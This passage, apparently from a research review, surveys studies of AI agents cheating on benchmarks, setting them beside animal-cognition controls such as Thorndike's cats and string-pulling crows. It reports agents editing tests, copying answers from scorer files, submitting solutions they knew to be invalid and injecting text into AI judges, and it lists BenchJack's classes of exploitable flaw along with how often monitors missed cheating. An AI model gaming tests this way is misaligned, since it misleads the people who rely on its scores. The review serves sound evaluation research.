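where *x* stands for the row's 50 measurements, *β* for the weights that an honest model can learn, and *b*ₑ for a fixed offset that belongs to source *e* and has nothing to do with the measurements. The same sources appear in the training data and the public test set, so a program can look up a source's average instead of predicting. The hidden test set has new sources, for which there is nothing to look up. In the second family, the training data contain near-copies of the public test rows, with the same values. In the third, the labels are coin flips, so an honest program cannot do better than 50% except by luck.

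Seven agents each made 180 runs, and two AI judges classified an average of 57.1% of them as reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, 20.8%. Kimi's rate was low partly because it did little work. It logged no experiments in 99 of its 178 judged runs, and its rate in the other 79 was 46.8%.

In half of all runs, the instructions included a validity rule that warned against leaks, duplicates and overlapping sources. The shortcut rate was 54.0% with the rule and 60.2% without it. Most of the difference came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8% with the rule, while DeepSeek V4 Pro took the shortcuts more often with it. In a further experiment, Prasad and colleagues asked agents to assess the validity of each attempt as they logged it, but this made no difference.

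Not all of this is cheating in the ordinary sense. A hospital that will keep treating the same patients should use each patient's history to make predictions, and a program that looks up a source's average does much the same. Without the validity rule, the agents' only instruction was to minimise error on the public test set, and the judges could count ordinary optimisation as reward hacking if the result failed on the hidden set. The 54.0% figure is stronger evidence because those agents had been warned.

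The judges were more lenient in the coin-flip family, where they found reward hacking in 16.3% of runs, compared with 82.5% for overlapping sources and 72.5% for near-copies. Agents in the coin-flip family often broke the instructions by using the public test labels to choose between models, but the judges did not count this as reward hacking unless the submitted program depended on it.

Six of the seven agents named the shortcut or questioned the method in the traces of at least 88% of their runs that both judges called reward hacking, so ignorance does not explain most of the hacks. In about a third of such runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly questioned whether its solution was valid and submitted it anyway.

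### Bait that a rule can detect

AI judges make mistakes, so *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) uses planted shortcuts that a simple program can recognise. The agents play text games such as Wordle and Sudoku, with access to a simulated file system. In single-player games, the shortcuts are a file containing the solution and a bug in the game's code. In two-player games, they are a file that reveals the opponent's instructions and one that lets the agent insert text into what the opponent reads. The harness records every use of a shortcut.

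Twelve models played 21 games in series of three, and on average they used a shortcut at least once in 17.2% of the series. Efroni (2026) applied the method to the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*.

A rule of this kind reliably shows what the agent did but not why. It flags an agent that opens the solution file, even if the agent was only looking around. The games' instructions did not forbid reading other files, and Roth and colleagues concede that an agent may open one out of curiosity.

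Four of their models also took part in BaitBench.

| Model | BaitBench, share of runs | Text games, share of series |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.4% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 20.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.8% | 19.0% |

Sonnet took the bait most often of the four models in the first test but ranked near the bottom in the second. The units differ, so the levels are not strictly comparable, but the change in order is hard to explain if each model has a general tendency to cheat that any bait would measure. The kind of bait matters within the games too. GPT-5.4-mini never opened a hidden solution file but exploited the planted bug in 40% of its series, so testers who had planted only solution files would have found no cheating by it.

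Similarly, the zoologist Schillings tried to put Hans off with various movements and failed, which gave him some reason to think that Hans ignored visual signs. According to Pfungst, Schillings failed because he did not know which signs Hans responded to.

An agent's recent experience also affects how often it takes a shortcut. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI*, Vaid (2026) planted an example of cheating in a shared record as a teammate's submission. The agents then got a new problem and an empty record. Of the agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. Testers who let agents share a workspace may therefore measure how cheating spreads as well as how often it begins.

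### Flaws that nobody planted

Weak points in real tests are usually oversights. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) reproduced a common one by leaving the scoring code in the agent's working folder. The agents had to improve a machine-learning model, and the instructions did not suggest touching the scoring code. In half of the runs, the agent changed it or tried to. When the researchers computed the score from a clean copy of the code outside the folder, no attempt succeeded.

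The study's two models, TinyLlama and a version of Qwen, are far weaker than current agents. The average tampering rate of one half may also hide a difference between the two agent designs. Each design supplied half the runs, so the average would be the same if one nearly always tampered and the other hardly ever did. The study's checks on its detectors are of more lasting value. The detectors caught tampering by a scripted attacker that cheated every time, and they raised no false alarms on a program that changed nothing.

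*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) also copies the layout of ordinary tests, and Thaman reports adding no weaknesses deliberately. The tasks involve several steps of office-like computer work, such as searching a large log for certain records. In one run, OpenAI's o3 found an index belonging to the scorer and copied the answers from it in two steps, instead of the roughly eight needed to do the task honestly.

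Across 13 models, most from 2024 and 2025, the rate of such exploits ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 11.8% for o3 and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Thaman then made the tasks harder to complete without the shortcuts, but left the shortcuts unchanged. The rate rose for every model, to 1.8% and 1.2% for the two Claude models and 19.6% for o3. Each Claude model's increase is too small to mean much on its own, but a model that doesn't use a shortcut on easy tasks may still use it on hard ones.

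Thaman also closed off the shortcuts with stricter checks and less access to files. Exploits fell from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. On the log task, o3 could do honestly what it had been doing by cheating, and solved the task once the index was out of reach. But the overall success rate may have held steady partly because many exploits had never gained the agent anything. Thaman measured success by recomputing the results outside the agent's environment, so forged results had been failing all along, although copied answers counted as successes.

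Newer models differ even more. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by an AI security company, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, from November 2026, cheated in 8.0% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, another Google model. Gray Swan defines cheating broadly, to include crossing boundaries as well as fooling a scorer. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. That is bad behaviour, but it doesn't necessarily inflate estimates of the agent's skill.

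The rate at which agents take planted bait may not match how often they cheat in ordinary tests. Prasad and colleagues call their 57.1% a lower bound on how often agents will pursue inflated scores when they can. That seems too strong, because the figure comes from an environment selected for producing the behaviour. Before building BaitBench, they tried two other kinds of project without planted shortcuts. In one, the agents did not clearly cheat, even when the instructions said that funding depended on the results. In the other, the agents cheated in four of five runs once the researchers had removed the rules against specific cheats. Prasad and colleagues then chose smaller tasks, partly because cheating had been harder to elicit in very open-ended ones.

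Bait may also be easier to find than a natural flaw, which would make a test overstate cheating. Roth and colleagues varied how deeply they buried the solution file, and agents used it less when it was harder to reach. Conversely, a model may recognise the bait as part of a test and leave it alone, which would make the test understate cheating. Agents also cheat without bait. In the capability tests of Britain's AI Security Institute, nobody planted shortcuts to tempt models or prompted them to cheat, yet all five models in the cybersecurity tests took banned shortcuts, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

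### What the agent could have done

These rates don't show whether an agent needed the shortcut, but occasionally a trace does. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to reconstruct the text of a news ticker from a video. It found the expected answer in a file that the testers had left exposed, but tried to read the video anyway. Its own version scored 0.368 for similarity, below the required 0.85, and it then submitted the text from the file. This agent had tried to do the task honestly and failed, at least on that attempt. When an agent copies the file straight away, the trace doesn't show whether it could have done the task without it.

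Roth and colleagues give a partial answer for their games by reporting how often each model won when it did not use a shortcut, about 52% of the time on average. That figure probably overstates the models' ability, because they used shortcuts more often in harder games and the games they played without them were likely easier.

False cues give more direct evidence, but few experiments seem to leave a wrong answer for an agent to find. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, comes closest by planting bad advice from the user. For each task, an AI model received the correct solution and wrote a plausible suggestion that pointed away from it, phrased as an opinion ("I think the issue is in..."). The task and the scoring stayed the same, so an agent could still pass by ignoring the advice.

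On Terminal-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 67.4% to 36.0% when it was given bad advice. So on at least 31 of every 100 tasks, it succeeded without the advice and failed with it. On those tasks it resembles the capable copier in the invented example. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell only from 67.9% to 61.7%, but the comparison is not quite fair, because Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote its own bad advice and a different model wrote Claude's.

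Scores also fell on SWE-bench Verified, from 90.0% to 75.5% for Claude and from 80.5% to 64.0% for GPT-5.5. These drops are harder to interpret because bug reports often include the reporter's own guess about the cause, and Wu and colleagues replaced that guess with a wrong one. Some of the drop may come from losing a useful hint. Bad advice also does not always lower scores, since Gemini 3.7 Flash did slightly better on SWE-bench Pro with it (63.0%) than without it (61.5%).

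An agent has good reason to take its user's advice seriously, so following it is not in itself a shortcut, as using a leaked answer would be. The experiment measures how far bad advice can lead an agent away from a solution it could have found, rather than how much the agent's ordinary score depends on leaks.

For single questions, researchers have planted false answers. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes how to do this with mathematics problems. A language model writes a wrong answer that a student might reach through a common mistake. The prompt then presents this answer to the model being tested as correct but illegally bought, and leaves that model to decide whether to use it. If the model solves the problem without the hint and gives the planted answer with it, the hint probably changed its answer, whatever the model writes about its reasoning. This comparison is useful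 because a model's stated reasoning can omit the hint, as Thaman notes, citing 2025 work by Anthropic.

Testers could do the same with a coding agent by leaving a plausible but wrong fix where it might look. The fix should fail in a distinctive way, as the answer 14 did for 3 plus 4, so that testers can tell whether an agent copied it or failed for another reason. They would also need to check that the planted file had not changed the task. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), which plants misleading requests and other hazards in office tasks, describes some suitable checks. Its researchers confirmed that an agent that does nothing would still fail all 3,678 versions of their tasks, that the agent could reach whatever a cue referred to, and that their scorer correctly classified 21 runs with known outcomes.

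Hans could not find out that 14 was wrong before he answered, but an agent that can run its code may try the planted fix, see it fail and keep changing the program until something works. It would then pass despite the false cue, and the testers would still have to find out whether it had understood the bug or found a fix by trial and error.

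## Subjects without the ability and tasks without a solution

Blocking or planting a cue can show how a particular agent got its score, but not what score an agent would get with none of the target ability. Testers can measure that baseline by giving the test to a subject that cannot have the ability, or by setting a task that nobody can pass honestly, so that any pass is a false positive.

Animal researchers need such controls when they ask whether an animal understands what others see or know. In a 2001 experiment by a group in Leipzig, a low-ranking and a high-ranking chimpanzee competed for food that a person had hidden behind one of two barriers. The low-ranking animal seemed more likely to get the food, and less likely to hold back, if its rival's door had been closed during the hiding. The group concluded that chimpanzees have some understanding of how seeing leads to knowing. Heyes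 (2014) objects in *Animal mindreading* that the low-ranking chimpanzee may only have learned that a rival who is visible during the hiding tends to win. A rival that knew where the food was may also have run to it faster and scared the other animal off.

Heyes's remedies include inanimate control stimuli and tests on species that probably can't read minds. In the contest for food, for example, researchers could replace the rival with an object. An object sees nothing, so if the chimpanzee held back just as often in front of it, the holding back would be poor evidence of mindreading. Researchers could also run the contest with animals that hardly anyone credits with mindreading. If those animals did just as well, success would not require mindreading.

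Neither control is decisive with animals. A chimpanzee might mistakenly see intentions in an object, as people do in puppets. If an unlikely species passed, someone could argue that it can read minds after all. Testers of AI agents have an easier job because they can write a program that lacks the ability and know exactly what it cannot do.

### Agents that do nothing

A null agent is a program that lacks the ability being tested. Testers run it to see what score it gets anyway. The idea is older than tests of agents. In 2024 Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues trained simple statistical programs to predict the answers to multiple-choice tests for language models from words and short phrases in the questions. The programs did well on several tests, although they had none of the abilities the tests were meant to measure. They had to learn some patterns to do this, but some agent tests give credit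 even to programs that have learned nothing.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that returns empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. An agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. The empty responses passed because 38% of the airline tasks are deliberately impossible. For instance, a customer asks to change a non-refundable ticket, and the agent is supposed to refuse. The scorer checks that the booking database has not changed, so an agent that does nothing passes. Another agent, which replied with the entire database, could pass a further 2% of tasks because the scorer only searched the reply for the right text.

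The idle program passed only tasks in which nothing should happen, while GPT-4o's 35% may include many in which it had to do something, so the scores don't show that GPT-4o was worse at customer service. Testers can't correct for this by subtracting 38 points from every agent's score, because a real agent can fail an impossible task by changing the ticket. They would do better to report scores on these two kinds of task separately.

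A test can have this fault even if it hides its answers well. *WildClawBench* (2026) has 60 tasks in which agents use a browser, files, email and a calendar. According to Hugging Face's *WildClawBench* page, the harness adds the answers and grading scripts only after the agent has finished. Yet when Shao and colleagues audited records of agent runs, they found an empty submission that had received full credit. When they checked that submissions were valid before scoring them, the score changed by 1.00, the largest possible gap. An agent may submit nothing because it crashed or gave up, so a score like this can mislead people even if the agent didn't try to cheat.

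Zhu and colleagues set two conditions for a sound test. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the target ability. Outcome validity means that the scorer records a pass if and only if the agent has solved the task. Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist turns these conditions into specific checks. For example, developers should keep the agent away from the answers, make sure it can't pass by guessing or by listing every possible answer, and compare results with suitable baselines. Of ten popular benchmarks they assessed, seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. An agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a test of paid programming jobs, without doing any of the jobs, because it could overwrite the tests in a password-protected archive without the password.

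The checklist also recommends the opposite of a null agent, an automatic solver known to be right. If it fails a task, the task or the scorer is broken. In OSWorld, a test of desktop computing, 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser had stopped working because websites had changed. Zhu and colleagues found that this made one leading agent's score on those tasks 28 points too low.

A null agent can also do some work, as long as the work doesn't need the target ability. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) asks agents to improve machine-learning programs from published research and compares them with a baseline that only tunes the programs' settings. If the baseline improves a program as much as an agent does, the agent's result is weak evidence that it had a scientific idea. This comparison is more demanding than one with an idle program, which would improve nothing.

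### Searching for exploits with BenchJack

Testing a benchmark with an idle program reveals only its most obvious faults. For *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built BenchJack, which uses a coding agent to look for ways to score on a benchmark without doing its tasks.

BenchJack first reads the benchmark's code to determine how tasks run and where the agent's output reaches the scorer. It then looks for eight classes of flaw, aided by tools that scan code for risky patterns, and lists each flaw with its location, its severity and the tasks it affects. Finally, it writes a program that exploits the flaws and keeps improving it to raise the score. The exploit must start the benchmark in the official way and use only information and actions available to an agent under test.

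| Class of flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent and scorer share an environment | On SWE-bench Verified, a file that the agent leaves behind can change the reported test results |
| Answers come with the test | NetArena's public code includes 5,000 questions with their answers |
| The scorer runs the agent's input as code | AgentBench does this with some answers to database questions |
| The agent can give instructions to an AI judge | WebArena puts the agent's answer into the judge's prompt without marking where it begins and ends |
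| Text matching is too weak | One long list of common answers passes many WebArena tasks |
| The scoring logic has gaps | MLE-bench does not record a failure when a submission makes the scorer crash |
| The scorer trusts output that the agent can change | FrontierSWE reads the score from a file that the agent can write |
| The agent has more permissions than it needs | AgentBench runs one of its components with full administrator rights |

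BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks, and its exploits got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a task. Their score was below 90% only on AgentBench, which combines several kinds of task. Most of the flaws affected either a single task or the whole benchmark, so one benchmark-wide flaw could affect more tasks than dozens of single-task flaws.

Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent repair the benchmarks. The repairs stopped almost all the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones when it searched again. The repairs cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still highly vulnerable. Wang and colleagues blame risky basic designs, such as running the agent and the scorer in the same process, which small repairs cannot fix.

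Wang and colleagues ran three rounds of repair and renewed attack on AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. Before the repairs, BenchJack could exploit nearly all the tasks, though somewhat fewer on AgentBench. Afterwards it could exploit fewer than 10% on each benchmark, and none on WebArena or OSWorld. The first repair had worked best on these four benchmarks, so the result shows what repair can do for a fairly well-designed benchmark. Another attacker might still find exploits where BenchJack found none, especially since the same coding agent, Claude Code, carried out both the attacks and the repairs.

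Wang and colleagues also offer a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions. One item tells developers to run a null agent that gives empty responses on every task and to treat any score above zero as a flaw. That is a good default, but it is too strict for τ-bench, where the right response to some customers is to leave the database unchanged. Developers could keep such tasks but require the agent to look up the ticket and explain why it is refusing, so that an idle program would fail.

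A null agent's pass proves that an agent can pass a test without solving its tasks, but not that any particular agent under test did so. BenchJack had the benchmark's source code and aimed only to raise the score. An agent under test usually sees one task at a time and is instructed to solve it. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering projects, therefore separates the two kinds of evidence. Its audit of leaderboard runs lists exploits that agents attempted in those runs and leaves out earlier trials in which the developers had instructed agents to attack the test.

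To find out how much real agents gained from a flaw, testers have to repair it and score the agents again. Zhu and colleagues did this for CVE-Bench, a test of agents' ability to break into websites. For one type of attack, the scorer looked for a certain command in the database log without checking that the database had executed it. This inflated the agents' results by 32.5 percentage points. When they removed a shortcut in another type of attack, success rates fell by 10%.

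### Rooms with nothing to find

Researchers can use a task on which every positive answer is wrong, instead of a subject that lacks the ability. Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011), in *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, did this with 18 police dogs and their handlers, all certified as teams to detect drugs, explosives or both. According to UC Davis (2011), the teams searched four rooms in a church chosen because it was unlikely ever to have contained drugs or explosives. None of the rooms contained a target scent, but the researchers told the handlers that each might contain up to three, and that a piece of red paper marked the location in two of the rooms. One room with paper and one without also contained sausage and tennis balls as decoys to attract the dogs.

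Each team searched each room twice, for a total of 144 searches. The handlers reported 225 alerts, all of them false. *False Alerts* (Erowid, 2011) reports that only 21 of the searches ended without an alert.

Police cannot count false alarms as reliably in ordinary work. Erowid also cites an official review of more than 10,000 drug-dog alerts in New South Wales, Australia, where only 26% of the resulting searches turned up drugs. But 60% of the people found without drugs admitted to some contact with cannabis or with places where people smoked it. Defenders of the dogs could therefore argue that the animals had smelled traces, an argument that is much harder to make about the alerts in the church.

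The average number of alerts was about the same in all four conditions, but the handlers' beliefs affected where they reported them. In the rooms with paper, handlers reported more alerts at the marked spot than elsewhere, and the paper influenced the location more than the decoys did. Searches with no alerts were more common in the rooms without paper. Lit and colleagues could not determine how many alerts came from the general expectation of finding something, because they had given the handlers that expectation about every room. They would have needed a comparison group of handlers who believed the rooms were empty.

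It is also unclear whether the dogs or their handlers made the mistakes, because the observer recorded an alert when the handler reported one. A dog may have responded to unintended signals from its handler, as Hans did, or a handler may have reported an alert that the dog never gave. *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior* warns of both errors. Lit wanted someone to repeat the study with video recordings of the teams, partly to look for hidden cues.

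Lit also cautioned that the results do not mean the teams cannot do their job. Tests in empty rooms measure false alarms, and a dog with many false alarms may still find drugs whenever they are present. But false alarms make its successes weaker evidence of ability, because a dog that alerted in every room would never miss a room with drugs, even if it could smell nothing.

### Tests that contradict the task

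*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) is a control for coding agents similar to the empty room. It takes tasks from SWE-bench Verified and from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, and changes the tests so that they contradict the task description. One puzzle asks for a program that counts the numbers in a range that are divisible by *k* and have as many even digits as odd ones. From 10 to 20, with *k* = 3, there are two such numbers, 12 and 18, but the altered test requires the answer three. Another version of each task adds a test that contradicts an existing one. The instructions tell agents to follow the description rather than a faulty test, so an agent can pass only by going against the description. Zhong and colleagues call the pass rate on these tasks the cheating rate.

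A language model wrote the altered tests, and some of them did not work as intended. To find the faulty ones on SWE-bench, the researchers ran the tests on the original programmer's fix and on an empty change, in effect a null agent. Both should have failed. The researchers removed the tasks on which either passed, which were 8.8% of those with one altered result and 3.4% of those with contradictory tests. After this and other checks, 349 tasks remained in each version.

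GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered result and on 54% of those with contradictory tests. On the contradictory tests, Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% and o3 on 49%, while GPT-4.1 seldom passed. The models cheated much less on the puzzles, and GPT-5 did so on only 2.9% of those with one altered result. All these models are well behind current ones, so the rates are a poor guide to today's agents. The effects of changing the set-up are more useful.

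Instructions made a large difference on the puzzles with contradictory tests. With the two loosest versions, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated on more than 85% of these puzzles. With the strictest version, which told agents to stop and point out any faulty test, GPT-5 cheated on 1% and o3 on 33%. One of the loose versions asked agents to follow the description and pass all the tests. Doing both was impossible, so an agent that passed was arguably obeying half of its instructions. But the other loose version did not ask agents to pass the tests, and they still cheated on most puzzles. On the SWE-bench tasks, looser instructions had a smaller effect, raising GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66% and Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%.

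The handlers in Lit's study could always report that a room was empty. In the main ImpossibleBench experiment, agents had instructions to stop at a faulty test, but the harness kept them working for a fixed number of turns and showed them which tests had failed. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end the run by flagging the task for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. For the two OpenAI models, at least, much of the cheating seems to have depended on having no way to stop and flag the task.

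Access to the tests also affected how much the models cheated. The Claude models mostly cheated by editing the tests, which the instructions forbade. GPT-5 and o3 used more varied methods. In one Django task, where the tests required a value to equal two different strings, GPT-5 created a type of object that counts as equal to any string. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero but also lowered honest performance. Making the tests read-only stopped the editing without that loss, but it could not stop tricks like GPT-5's.

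Few agents passed when the tests were hidden, and most of those that did seem to have written programs general enough to handle unexpected cases. Calling that cheating would be unfair. In another case, Opus 4.1 let an outdated setting override its replacement and explained that this kept the program compatible with older code. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model was making an excuse or had misunderstood the task. A pass therefore proves that the result contradicts the task description, but it is weaker evidence of why the agent produced that result.

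Testers can check a detector against known violations by counting how many it misses. AI monitors caught 86 to 89% of the cheating on the puzzles, but only 42 to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks. The monitors were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. Still, anyone who relies on an AI judge to count cheating could first check it this way.

A high cheating rate shows that a model is willing to break the rules, at least in that set-up, but it doesn't show that the model lacks skill on tasks that have an honest solution. The more capable models in the study generally cheated more, and models cheated more on impossible versions of easy tasks than on impossible versions of hard ones. This is compatible with Thaman's finding that making ordinary tasks harder raised the rate of exploits. An impossible task has no honest solution, however easy the original was, and an agent may need to understand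 the code before it can cheat successfully. Because failed attempts at cheating don't count, a low rate doesn't prove restraint either. GPT-4.1 may have been unwilling to cheat, or it may have been bad at it.

It would be a mistake to subtract the cheating rate from a model's ordinary score, because an agent that can solve a task has less need to cheat. Suppose that an agent could honestly solve a share *h* of the ordinary tasks, and that it cheats successfully on a share *c* of the rest. Its score is then

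*S* = *h* + *c*(1 − *h*)

and therefore *h* = (*S* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). Psychologists use the same formula to correct test scores for guessing. When agents could submit several times, the models averaged 83% on ordinary SWE-bench tasks with visible tests and 38% on the contradictory ones. The formula gives an honest score of about 73%, whereas subtraction would give 45%.

The estimate assumes that agents cheat as often on fair tasks they can't solve as on impossible ones. They may cheat less, since the tasks they can't solve are mostly hard, and Zhong and colleagues found less cheating on hard tasks. They may cheat more, because a fair task has no contradiction to give them a reason to stop. When agents had only one submission, the averages were 80% and 33%, and the formula gives about 70%. On these rough figures, repeated attempts with feedback helped the agents a little with honest work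 as well as with cheating.

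## Counting attempts and withholding feedback

Repeated attempts help an agent whether or not it understands its task. Animal researchers faced this problem with cats that open doors. The naturalist George Romanes described a coachman's cat that opened a stable door by jumping up, holding the handle with one paw, pressing the thumb latch with the other and pushing against the doorpost with its hind legs. Romanes concluded that such cats have a definite idea of how a door works. The psychologist Edward Thorndike suspected that they had scrambled about until some movement happened to open the door, and that nobody could tell which explanation was right by looking only at the finished performance.

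Thorndike's *Animal intelligence* (1911) describes experiments on how cats learn. He shut hungry cats in small wooden boxes with food in plain sight outside, and repeatedly timed how long each took to get out by pulling a loop, turning a button or some similar act. He put eight cats in a box with a thumb latch. All eight pressed the latch at some point while clawing at everything in reach, five got out, and three learned to go for the latch as soon as they were inside. Thorndike argued that if three cats in eight can learn this by accident in a small box, three in a thousand may well do it with a real door. Stories about cats opening doors presumably come from those few successes.

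### Reading a learning curve

The door of box A opened when the cat pulled a wire loop hanging at the front, six inches above the floor. Cat 12, a few months old, escaped 24 times. The first six escapes took 160, 30, 90, 60, 15 and 28 seconds. The next six took 11 to 30 seconds each, and the last twelve took at most 14. By the end, the cat needed 6 or 7 seconds.

Thorndike argued that a cat that works out what the loop does should pull it at once from then on, so its escape times should drop steeply at some trial and stay down. In scores of records, he found no such drop for any act that was complicated or hard to pick out. He wrote that the gradual slope "shows the absence of reasoning".

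Cat 12's times fit the argument imperfectly. They fall from 160 seconds to 30 after a single success, rise to 90, and later fall from 60 to 15 between the fourth and fifth trials. No time after that is above 30, so someone looking for a moment of insight could place it between those two trials. The cat had also already learned to open two other boxes, one with a button and one with a lever, and Thorndike found that such experience makes cats more inclined to claw at loose objects.

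Even a clean, sudden drop in escape time would not prove understanding, as Thorndike conceded. If the act is simple and the cat is attending to its paw, one success may fix the habit. Cats came close to this in the box with the lever and in one where they had to reach between the bars and pull a string. The monkeys he tested later learned most of their mechanisms suddenly, and he admitted that it was natural to credit them with an idea of the hook or the bar. He held back because sharper eyes, nimbler hands or faster habit formation could produce the same records. Some of the monkeys' behavior was also hard to reconcile with reasoning. One had learned to open a door by turning a bar, and when Thorndike added a second bar, it turned the first one thirteen times before trying the other.

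The method of scoring can also make gradual learning look sudden. In another set of tests, Thorndike recorded only whether a monkey came down from its perch at a signal that never brought food. Its inclination to come down may have weakened a little each time, but the record would have changed only when it became too weak to move the animal. Pass-or-fail scores for agents have the same effect. A program can get steadily better over twenty submissions and go from fail to pass only on the last.

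An animal can understand a task and still improve at it slowly. A cat escapes faster as it gives up useless movements, but also as it gets better at the useful one, just as a person who knows how a knot works still ties it faster after twenty tries. In one version of the boxes, the string ran outside, out of the cat's sight, so even a clever cat could not see why pulling the loop opened the door.

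Thorndike had better evidence in the cats that succeeded and then failed. With the thumb latch, cat 1 got out in 50 seconds on its fourth trial but had not got out after an hour on its last. Thorndike argued that if it had reasoned its way out several times, it should have been able to do so again. The latch dropped back unless the cat pushed the door at the same moment, so the cat might have known what to do but done it clumsily, though that seems less likely over a full hour.

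Thorndike's box Z had no mechanism for the cat to work. He opened the door himself whenever the cat licked itself or, for some cats, scratched itself. Understanding doors was no help, because nothing in the box connected licking or scratching with the door. The cats learned to escape anyway, and before long they licked or scratched as soon as he put them in. Since reward alone can teach a cat to escape from box Z, a cat's escape from box A is not by itself evidence that it understands loops and strings.

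Even if cats learned box A faster than box Z, as they should if they understood it, the difference could have other causes. Cats lick more often than they pull loops, and they may pay less attention when they lick. Thorndike did notice one difference that a time-curve would not show. In box Z, the act shrank to a quick turn of the head or a wave of the paw. If the door stayed shut after this feeble version, the cat did not try again at once, whereas with a latch it would have. He said he did not know why. Perhaps cats do treat a latch differently from a lick, but that would fall far short of showing that they know how a latch works.

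Learning curves for agents raise the same questions. *EdgeBench* (2026), from the Seed research group at the Chinese company ByteDance, has 134 long tasks in science, programming, mathematics, games and office work. An agent works on each for at least 12 hours, and can submit its work to the scorer again and again and see the result. Averaged over all the tasks, the best score so far after time *t* follows the curve

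*S*(*t*) = *S*ₘₐₓ / (1 + (*t*ₘᵢ𝒹 / *t*)^*β*)

where *S*ₘₐₓ is the ceiling, *t*ₘᵢ𝒹 the time at which the agent reaches half of it, and *β* the steepness of the rise. The fit is extremely close for all five models tested. But the curves for single tasks look nothing like it. They have long plateaus, sudden breakthroughs and relapses, and the average becomes smooth only as more tasks go into it. Anyone who applied Thorndike's argument to the average would conclude that agents never have a sudden success, which is false.

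A curve of the best score so far can never go down, so it also hides drops in performance, the kind of evidence that was most useful to Thorndike. On that measure, cat 1's best time for the thumb latch would remain 50 seconds even if it later spent hours in the box.

### Hiding the food from the crow

Another way to test for trial and error is to remove the feedback without changing the number of attempts. Some birds can get food that hangs from a perch on a long string. The bird pulls up a length of string with its beak, steps on it to stop it slipping back, and repeats this until it has the food. Crows and parrots often manage this within seconds of first touching the string, and some researchers proposed that they imagine the solution before they act. *How Insightful Is ‘Insight’?* lists string-pulling among the behaviours that fit common definitions of insight. One such definition, from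 the zoologist William Thorpe, requires a sudden new response that the animal did not reach by trial and error. Other definitions collected in *The irreconcilability of insight* also contrast sudden success with steady improvement, much as Thorndike did.

*An Investigation into the Cognition Behind Spontaneous String Pulling in New Caledonian Crows* (Taylor, Medina and colleagues, 2010) tested a different explanation, that the sight of the meat coming nearer rewards each movement as the bird makes it. Each pull brings the meat closer, and stepping on the string keeps it there. If this explanation is right, the crow is learning by trial and error, but each trial lasts only a second or so. An observer who counts only whole attempts will see the bird succeed on its first attempt.

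The two explanations predict different results if the bird cannot watch the meat. Taylor and colleagues hung the string through a hole three centimetres wide in a sheet of plywood, so that a crow could see the meat only from directly above, and even then could not easily judge its distance. This should hardly affect a crow that is following a plan. Four crows first did the ordinary task ten times. Three of them got the meat on the first trial and the other on the second. Once they had learned the task, they followed a pull with a step about 96% of the time. With the plywood in place, this fell to 56%, they made ten times as many errors, and they got the meat in only about half of the trials. They made most of the errors when they had not looked down the hole first.

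Four other crows had never pulled string before they encountered the plywood. One learned to get the meat, slowly and with many mistakes. Another pulled the string 188 times but never stepped on it.

Blocking the view might have hindered the birds in some other way, such as by making it awkward to stand and pull. So a last group of four inexperienced crows had the same plywood and a mirror that showed them the meat from the side. Two of them solved the problem, about as efficiently as the experienced birds. Pfungst did the same kind of check when he let the questioner step into view of a horse still wearing blinders.

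The check is much weaker here, though. The other two crows failed, and one of them seemed upset by the mirror. One of the successful birds twice got the meat with its back to the mirror. All the groups were tiny. For the drop in the experienced crows, the statistical test gave a probability of one in sixteen, the lowest it can give with four birds, however large the effect. Taylor and colleagues call their results inconclusive and ask for larger samples.

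In a further experiment, the Auckland group removed feedback at the moment of choice. The Royal Society's *Crows do not plan their clever tricks* (2012) reports that crows saw two strings lying flat, each with meat at the far end, and one visibly broken by a ten-centimetre gap. The birds had to choose before moving either string, so the approach of the meat could not yet guide them. No crow significantly preferred the unbroken string, and only one ever got the food. People given the task succeeded. Since the crows had no clear preference, they must sometimes have started on the unbroken string, so they presumably gave up before the meat reached them.

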